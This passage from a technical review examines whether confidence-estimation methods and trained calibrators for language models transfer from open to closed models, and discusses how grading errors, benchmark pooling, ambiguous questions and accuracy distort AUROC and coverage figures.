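| GPT-5.2 | 0.741 | – | 0.776 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.658 | 0.687 | – |
| Both other models | 0.877 | 0.861 | 0.790 |
| All three, including the target | 0.882 | 0.877 | 0.873 |

The calibrator trained on open Qwen3.5 did worst on both closed models. On GPT-5-mini, its AUROC was 0.658, barely better than the 0.645 from the model's own stated confidence in a separate test. Combining stated confidence with answer length gave 0.693 without using a language model as calibrator.

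The average is 0.67 from open to closed, 0.73 from closed to open and 0.73 from closed to closed. Moving from a closed model to Qwen3.5 was no harder than moving between the two GPT models, so the weakness seems to lie in Qwen3.5's answers as training material rather than in the difference between open and closed models. With only one open model to train on, we can't tell whether others would have the same problem. Qwen3.5-397B is also very large, so the experiment doesn't test the common case of training on a small model.

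Adding a second model's answers to the training data helped much more than choosing a better single model. On GPT-5-mini's answers, the calibrator scored 0.741 when trained on GPT-5.2's answers, 0.658 when trained on Qwen3.5's, and 0.877 when trained on both, which is almost as good as including GPT-5-mini's own answers. The open model's answers were therefore useful alongside a closed model's, even though they did poorly alone.

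Hayes and colleagues note that the pooled training set was larger as well as more varied, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of variety. Size alone probably can't explain the jump. In another of their tests, 2,000 training answers gave 91% of the full performance and 5,000 gave 96%, so doubling a set of about 4,000 should add only a few hundredths. However, that test trained and tested on answers from the same models, and extra data might help more when the target is new. The calibrators in the last row, which scored 0.873 to 0.882, had trained on the target's answers, so their scores don't measure transfer.

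### Adding weaker models to the training set

A second experiment started with the four strongest sources and added weaker ones, measuring the average AUROC on eleven unseen models.

| Training sources | Training answers | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6, Kimi 3 | 19,505 | 0.649 |
| The same plus GPT-5-mini | 24,089 | 0.778 |
| The same plus GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5 | 32,419 | 0.814 |

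Each total is the sum of the models' answer counts in the final training set. Adding GPT-5-mini's answers increased the total by less than a quarter but raised AUROC by 0.129, which again suggests that the kind of answer matters more than the number. This was the largest gain, and it came from adding a closed model. The last step added one closed and one open model together, so their effects can't be separated.

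Most of the unseen models in the study are open and much weaker than Claude Fable 5. A calibrator trained only on the strongest models may have had no examples of the kinds of mistake that Mistral-7B makes, and Mistral-7B's score did rise at each step. The experiment therefore mostly measures transfer from strong models to weaker ones. An API user who trains on open models usually needs transfer from weaker models to stronger ones, and an average over eleven targets doesn't show how much the weaker sources helped with the strongest targets.

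Xiao and colleagues pooled eight open models for training but reported no results on closed models. Hayes and colleagues tested on closed models but trained on only one open model. A better test would be to train one calibrator on answers from several open models of different sizes and another on the same number of answers from closed models, then compare them on closed models that neither had seen in training.

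### Training on the target's own answers

A user who can grade some of the target model's answers doesn't need a calibrator trained on other models. Mbacke, Belbahri and Loaiza-Ganem (2026), in *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models*, argue that such grades usually exist, because nobody should deploy a model without testing it on their own task. Their method uses existing confidence scores as features. It also finds the 20 most similar graded questions and adds features for how similar they are and whether the model got them right. A new answer is more likely to be right if the model got most of those questions right. They train a logistic regression and a random forest on these features and keep whichever has the higher AUROC.

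Each cell in the table gives the AUROC of stated confidence, the best of four sampling-based scores, and the trained method, in that order. The trained method combines both kinds of score with the features from similar questions.

| Questions | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1-nano | Llama 4 Maverick (open) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 0.743 / 0.645 / 0.770 | 0.697 / 0.648 / 0.741 | 0.626 / 0.693 / 0.710 | – |
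| Natural Questions | 0.715 / 0.709 / 0.774 | 0.703 / 0.725 / 0.762 | 0.734 / 0.751 / 0.790 | 0.727 / 0.762 / 0.796 |
| SciQ | 0.895 / 0.653 / 0.911 | 0.837 / 0.702 / 0.874 | 0.769 / 0.719 / 0.843 | 0.853 / 0.580 / 0.857 |
| SimpleQA | 0.632 / 0.769 / 0.782 | 0.640 / 0.790 / 0.786 | 0.644 / 0.725 / 0.755 | 0.624 / 0.778 / 0.787 |

Whether stated confidence or sampling does better varies within the GPT-4.1 family, although all three models are closed and come from the same developer. On CommonsenseQA, stated confidence leads by 0.098 on GPT-4.1, but sampling leads by 0.067 on GPT-4.1 nano. The order also changes on Natural Questions, but GPT-4.1's gap there is 0.006, which is too small to count as a difference. On the other two sets, the order depends more on the questions than on the model, since stated confidence does better on SciQ and sampling does better on SimpleQA for all four models,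 including the open one.

The trained method removes the need to choose between the two existing scores. It has the highest AUROC for every pairing of model and dataset except GPT-4.1-mini on SimpleQA, where it is 0.004 behind, and on the GPT-4.1 models it beats the better of the two scores by an average of 0.03. Much of that gain seems to come from combining the scores. When Mbacke and colleagues left out the sampling scores, which require 20 extra answers per question, the trained method beat stated confidence by an average of only 0.015. The method also uses a separate classifier for each model and dataset, and the datasets had 4,326 to 10,000 questions, so grading the answers could be a lot of work.

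They also tested APRICOT on the three GPT-4.1 models and got AUROCs between 0.412 and 0.543, far below what Ulmer and colleagues reported for GPT-3.5. They did not tune its default settings, and the ECE figures suggest that something went wrong. On SciQ, APRICOT's ECE for GPT-4.1 was 0.966. SciQ is an easy science exam, so the most likely explanation is that GPT-4.1 got nearly every question right and the calibrator gave nearly every answer a confidence close to zero.

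## What does an AUROC show, and what does it leave out?

Most of the evidence so far consists of AUROCs. An AUROC depends on the uncertainty method, how researchers grade the answers, and which questions they combine. The grading or the choice of questions can make a method look worse on a closed model than on an open one, even if it ranks both models' answers equally well. Two models with the same AUROC can also differ greatly in how many answers a user can safely accept.

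### Mistakes in the grading

Every AUROC needs a grade for each answer, and some grades are wrong. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, worked out what those mistakes do. Let A be the AUROC with perfect grading, p the share of "right" grades that are accurate, and q the share of "wrong" grades that are accurate. If the mistakes have nothing to do with the confidence scores, their formula simplifies to

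measured AUROC = 0.5 + (A − 0.5)(p + q − 1)

When p and q are both 0.9, a true AUROC of 0.80 becomes 0.74 and a true AUROC of 0.70 becomes 0.66. Both move towards 0.5, but the better method still scores higher.

This preserves the ranking of methods on one model, but not comparisons between models, because p and q depend on the model's accuracy. Suppose a grader misjudges 3% of right answers and 3% of wrong ones. For a model with 60% accuracy, a true AUROC of 0.80 is measured as 0.78. For a model with 95% accuracy, it is measured as 0.69, because more than a third of the answers marked wrong are right. GPT-5-mini got about 95% of the CoQA questions right in Wang and Zhang's benchmark, so some of the low AUROCs there could come from grading errors.

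Grading mistakes can change the ranking of methods if they are related to the uncertainty scores. When a grader wrongly passes answers with low uncertainty scores, or wrongly fails answers with high ones, the method's AUROC comes out too high. The opposite pattern makes it too low. Methods normally don't use the grades, so the relationship has to come from something in the question or answer that affects both the scores and the grading mistakes.

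Answer length can inflate an AUROC. ROUGE-L, a common grading formula, finds the longest sequence of words that an answer shares with the reference answer, and its F1 version penalises extra words. If the reference is "Canberra", the answer "Canberra" scores 1, but "The capital of Australia is the city of Canberra" scores 0.2 and is graded wrong, because the usual pass mark is 0.5. Sequence probability also penalises length, so it gives the long answer low confidence, and the AUROC rises as if the method had caught an error.

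Santilli and colleagues tested how much the grading matters by grading the same answers in seven ways. They tried eight uncertainty methods on four question sets and four open models of about 7 billion parameters, which had to answer in a complete sentence. The ranking of the methods changed with the grader. Answer length alone did about as well as real methods when the grading relied on word overlap or embedding similarity, but it came last when a language model did the grading.

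They also collected four human judgements on each of 450 answers from Qwen2.5-7B. Graders based on language models agreed best with the human judgements, and their grades did not clearly depend on length.

A shared bias of this kind could explain why Pedapati and colleagues' transferred calibrators slightly outperformed GPT-4's stated confidence. The calibrators used word overlap as a feature, and the grades were also based on word overlap.

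Santilli and colleagues suggest that a language-model grader's mistakes could depend on vocabulary or writing style, which might also affect stated confidence. They also warn against using one model both to grade answers and to estimate confidence. Hayes and colleagues did this with GPT-5-mini, which graded five of their twenty benchmarks and also served as a baseline that judged whether answers were right. That baseline barely beat chance, so any help from the overlap was small.

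### Pooling easy and hard benchmarks

A pooled AUROC compares every right answer with every wrong one, even when they come from different benchmarks. The next table breaks down Hayes and colleagues' test of Llama-3.1-8B on seven sets of 100 hard questions. SPUQ compares answers to altered prompts, and Pinocchio is their trained calibrator. The last column shows a deliberately crude score, which uses the model's accuracy on each benchmark as the confidence for every answer in it. That column and the averages are calculated here from their figures.

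| Benchmark | Right answers | SPUQ | Pinocchio | Benchmark accuracy as the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 53 | 0.422 | 0.951 | 0.500 |
| ChemBench | 43 | 0.568 | 0.583 | 0.500 |
| GPQA | 29 | 0.556 | 0.598 | 0.500 |
| HLE | 14 | 0.549 | 0.869 | 0.500 |
| OmniMath | 6 | 0.876 | 0.783 | 0.500 |
| BBEH | 3 | 0.478 | 0.641 | 0.500 |
| SimpleQA | 2 | 0.827 | 0.791 | 0.500 |
| Average of the seven | – | 0.611 | 0.745 | 0.500 |
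| All 700 answers pooled | 150 | 0.482 | 0.811 | 0.810 |

The crude score doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones within any benchmark, yet its pooled AUROC is almost the same as Pinocchio's. Only 11% of the 82,500 pairs in the pooled calculation contain two answers from the same benchmark. Most of the others combine answers from benchmarks of very different difficulty, such as a right answer from LiveBench and a wrong one from SimpleQA. A score ranks such a pair correctly if it is higher for LiveBench than for SimpleQA.

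Pinocchio's average of 0.745 shows that it does much more than this, but you can't tell that from the pooled figure. For a chemist checking Llama-3.1-8B's answers, the 0.583 on ChemBench is more relevant than the 0.811. Pooling also increases Pinocchio's lead over the best sampling-based method, a conformal one, from 0.11 to 0.24.

SPUQ's score instead falls, from an average of 0.611 across benchmarks to 0.482 when they are pooled. The average is weak evidence that pooling hid a good method, because it gives SimpleQA's two right answers as much weight as LiveBench's 53. SPUQ averages 0.515 without SimpleQA and OmniMath, which have eight right answers between them. Weighting each benchmark by its number of pairs gives 0.545 for SPUQ and 0.741 for Pinocchio.

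The same problem affects Pinocchio's headline result on the models it was trained on. Its pooled AUROC there is 0.863, but its average over the twenty benchmarks is 0.793. Scoring each question by its benchmark's accuracy would give a pooled AUROC of about 0.75, again calculated here from the published accuracies. The best baseline that needs only one request, which combines stated confidence and answer length, reaches just 0.649. Part of Pinocchio's lead over such baselines therefore comes from recognising which kinds of question are hard.

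Pinocchio's prompt includes the benchmark and model names, which directly help it with this. Removing the model's name lowers its AUROC from 0.863 to 0.850, and removing the benchmark's name as well lowers it to 0.813. Even without the names, a question's wording may reveal which benchmark it comes from. Hayes and colleagues don't say whether they retrained the calibrator without the names. If they removed the names only for testing, the unfamiliar prompt could explain some of the drop.

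A better test compares answers to the same question, so that difficulty is the same for each answer. Hayes and colleagues found 397 questions that some of Pinocchio's training models got right and others got wrong, with 2,389 answers in total. Pinocchio's average AUROC within a question was 0.726. It could have scored well by favouring the stronger models, so the researchers also swapped answers between models while leaving the model names in place, and the AUROC was still 0.705. This rules out reliance on the names, though a calibrator might also identify a strong model by its style.

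Even within a single benchmark, a method can get a high AUROC by tracking how hard the questions are. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* therefore recommends comparing every method with a score based only on question difficulty. On synthetic arithmetic problems, semantic entropy had AUROCs of 0.830 and 0.867 in two runs. A simple text-matching rule that counted digits and operations got 0.839 and 0.830 without using a language model. On GSM8K, semantic entropy scored 0.871 for the small open model Gemma-3 1B, while the difficulty score got only 0.649. Only the GSM8K result shows that comparing the model's answers added anything beyond difficulty, even though semantic entropy had similar AUROCs on both benchmarks.

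### Questions that need clarification

Most benchmarks contain only well-formed questions, but users also ask questions that leave out a key detail, such as when "that building" went up, without saying which building they mean. *Why Don't You Know?* also tested its 16 methods on such questions, which it made by removing a key detail from each of its 539 single-answer questions. The right response was to ask for clarification, and any definite answer counted as wrong. The models almost never asked, with Llama-3.1-8B doing so for 3.5% of the questions and GPT-4.1 for none.

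The table shows AUROC on the well-formed questions alone and then on both kinds together.

| Model | Sequence probability | Semantic entropy | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.796 → 0.770 | 0.807 → 0.782 | 0.691 → 0.651 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.778 → 0.710 | 0.804 → 0.734 | 0.723 → 0.711 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 0.772 → 0.717 | 0.767 → 0.715 | 0.793 → 0.773 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.812 → 0.732 | 0.847 → 0.745 | 0.819 → 0.740 |
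| GPT-4.1 (closed) | 0.722 → 0.729 | 0.731 → 0.715 | 0.921 → 0.662 |

Adding ambiguous questions lowered the AUROC of all 16 methods on the four open models and of 15 methods on GPT-4.1, where the AUROC of sequence probability rose by 0.007. AUROC usually falls because a model's answers all follow the same interpretation of the question, so its samples agree and its tokens have high probabilities.

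On GPT-4.1, stated confidence dropped from first place to thirteenth. The drop is weak evidence of how well GPT-4.1 detects its factual errors, because it got only 28 of the well-formed questions wrong. Ambiguous questions account for 95% of its wrong answers in the mixed set, compared with about 75% of Llama-3.1-8B's. For a strong model, the mixed set therefore mostly measures how well a method detects ambiguous questions, while for a weaker model it also measures how well the method detects factual errors.

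The result doesn't extend to all closed models either. The study also scored five text-only methods on GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 by prediction rejection ratio. Graph measures did best on both models when all the questions were well-formed. When ambiguous questions were included, stated confidence did best on both, with a ratio of 0.577 on GPT-5.4 and 0.387 on GPT-5.6.

### What calibration misses

Calibration measures don't capture everything that AUROC misses. *Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification To Improve Decisions From Black-Box Models* (Melo, Varoquaux and Le Morvan, 2026) distinguishes what the common measures capture. AUROC reflects how predictive a score is, while the Brier score and similar rules reflect overall uncertainty. Calibration measures reflect only part of the uncertainty that comes from a model's lack of knowledge, because they average over answers with similar scores. The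 differences hidden by that average cause what statisticians call grouping loss.

Suppose a model answers equal numbers of history and chemistry questions and gives every answer a confidence of 0.8. If 95% of the history answers and 65% of the chemistry answers are right, overall accuracy is 80% and ECE is zero. But a user who relies on that confidence for chemistry will find 35% of the answers wrong, rather than the expected 20%. Using each subject's accuracy as the confidence for its answers would lower the Brier score from 0.160 to 0.1375, and the difference of 0.0225 is the grouping loss.

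Melo and colleagues found substantial grouping loss when language models answered questions, though less in larger models and in instruction-tuned ones. Their estimates can also identify groups of questions on which a model is systematically over- or underconfident. An API user could use these estimates to check whether a recalibrated score is reliable for each kind of question or only on average.

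### How many answers can a user accept?

Coverage, the share of answers a user can accept, depends on the model's accuracy as well as on AUROC. Suppose the scores of right and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width, spaced to give an AUROC of 0.80. A user who tolerates errors in 10% of the accepted answers could accept about 87% of answers from a model with 85% accuracy, but only about 17% from a model with 55% accuracy.

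Seifi and colleagues saw this in their twelve open multimodal models. Average AUROC varied only between 0.67 and 0.75 across models, but coverage at a 20% error limit ranged from 20% to 61%, largely because some models were more accurate. Seifi and colleagues also give the highest coverage any method could achieve. With accuracy a and error limit r, a perfect ranking allows coverage of a/(1 − r), capped at 100%.

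Pinocchio's coverage is modest even on models whose answers it was trained on.

| Error limit | GPT-5-mini | GPT-5.2 | Qwen3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29% | 35% | 27% |
| 5% | 14% | 17% | 21% |

A little over half of the answers in this test were right, so a perfect ranking would allow just under 60% coverage at either limit. Qwen3.5 has the highest coverage at the 5% limit, even though Pinocchio's AUROC is lowest on that model (0.835, against 0.886 on GPT-5-mini). This can happen because AUROC depends on the whole ranking, while coverage at a strict limit depends only on the top of it. The differences may also be due to chance, because each model's 5% figure is based on only 90 to 120 accepted answers, about five of them wrong.

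These coverage figures hold only if the user knows where to set the threshold. That is harder on a new model, because Pinocchio's scores needed recalibrating on the four unseen open models. With 100 graded answers from each model, isotonic regression, which fits a rising step function, lowered the ECE to between 0.05 and 0.06, slightly better than Platt scaling. Hayes and colleagues report no ECE for the unseen closed models, including GPT-6 Astra, so it isn't clear how far off an old threshold would be on them.

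Calibration also gets worse on new kinds of question. When Hayes and colleagues left subject areas out of the training data, the ECE on those areas was 0.271. Platt scaling on about 100 graded answers from the new area reduced it to 0.050. The ranking also got worse, and recalibration couldn't fix that.

A hundred graded answers may be enough to rescale the scores, but they are too few to confirm that the error rate is below a given limit. At 30% coverage, about 30 of the 100 answers would be above the threshold. If three of those 30 were wrong, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 27%. To be 95% confident that it was below 10%, a user would need to find at most five errors in 105 accepted answers, which would mean grading about 350 answers in all.

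### When one threshold works for several benchmarks

Seifi and colleagues also tested fixed thresholds. For each model and method, they chose one threshold using up to 60 answers from each benchmark and applied it to all the benchmarks. They measured its accuracy as the share of answers that were either right and accepted or wrong and flagged. Accuracy averaged over three methods ranged from 62.0% to 72.2% across the twelve models. They conclude that a single threshold transfers better for stronger models.

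Part of that improvement comes from the models' higher accuracy, though. Accepting every answer is the correct decision whenever the model is right, so a strong model makes a poorly placed threshold look better than it is. For the two generations of InternVL with 8 billion parameters, the thresholds gave the correct decision 66.7% and 70.8% of the time. Accepting everything would have been correct 57.3% and 67.4% of the time, so the benefit of using a threshold fell from 9.4 percentage points to 3.4.

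Two methods with the same AUROC can differ in how well a single threshold works. On short answers, P(True) and semantic entropy with five samples both had an AUROC of 0.69, but a single threshold made the correct decision 67.9% of the time with semantic entropy and 64.3% with P(True). Accepting every answer was correct 62.0% of the time. The best threshold for P(True) seems to vary more from one benchmark to the next. None of the twelve models was closed, so these results concern transfer between sets of questions, not from open to closed models.

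### A test that could show transfer

A researcher could test whether methods transfer from open to closed models by trying them on the same questions with matched pairs of models, one open and one closed. Developers rarely publish the size of closed models, so the most practical way to match a pair is by similar accuracy on those questions. There should be at least six pairs, drawn from several developers. If being closed made no difference, all six pairs would still differ in the same direction about 3% of the time by chance. With five pairs, this would happen about 6% of the time, which is too often to rule out luck.

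Each benchmark should be hard enough that every model gets about 200 answers wrong, which would keep the standard error of an AUROC to around 0.02. Questions with several valid answers and questions that need clarification should have their own results. People should check a sample of each model's grades, especially the "wrong" grades of the most accurate models. Every response should be in the required format, or the test could repeat the artefact that made hedging look so useful in small models.

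The main result would be a separate AUROC for each benchmark, next to the AUROC of a score based only on difficulty. To compare methods A and B, the researcher would calculate

D = (A_closed − B_closed) − (A_open − B_open)

where each term is an AUROC. If A leads B by 0.05 on the open model and trails it by 0.06 on the closed one, D is −0.11. A paired bootstrap that recalculates all four AUROCs from each draw of questions would give an interval for D. That doesn't cover the randomness of the models' own samples, so the sampling-based methods need several full runs. In *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*, fresh samples for the same questions could change an AUROC by about 0.04.

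To test whether a threshold transfers, the researcher would choose one on the open model's answers, for example to keep errors at 10%, and record it before looking at the closed model's results. They would apply it unchanged to the closed model and report coverage and the error rate, then refit it on 100 graded answers and report both again. Suppose coverage was 40% on the open model. If it falls to 15% on the closed model and 4% of the accepted answers are wrong, the threshold meets the error target but rejects more answers than necessary. If coverage rises to 70% and 20% of the accepted answers are wrong, the threshold has failed, even if the AUROC is high.
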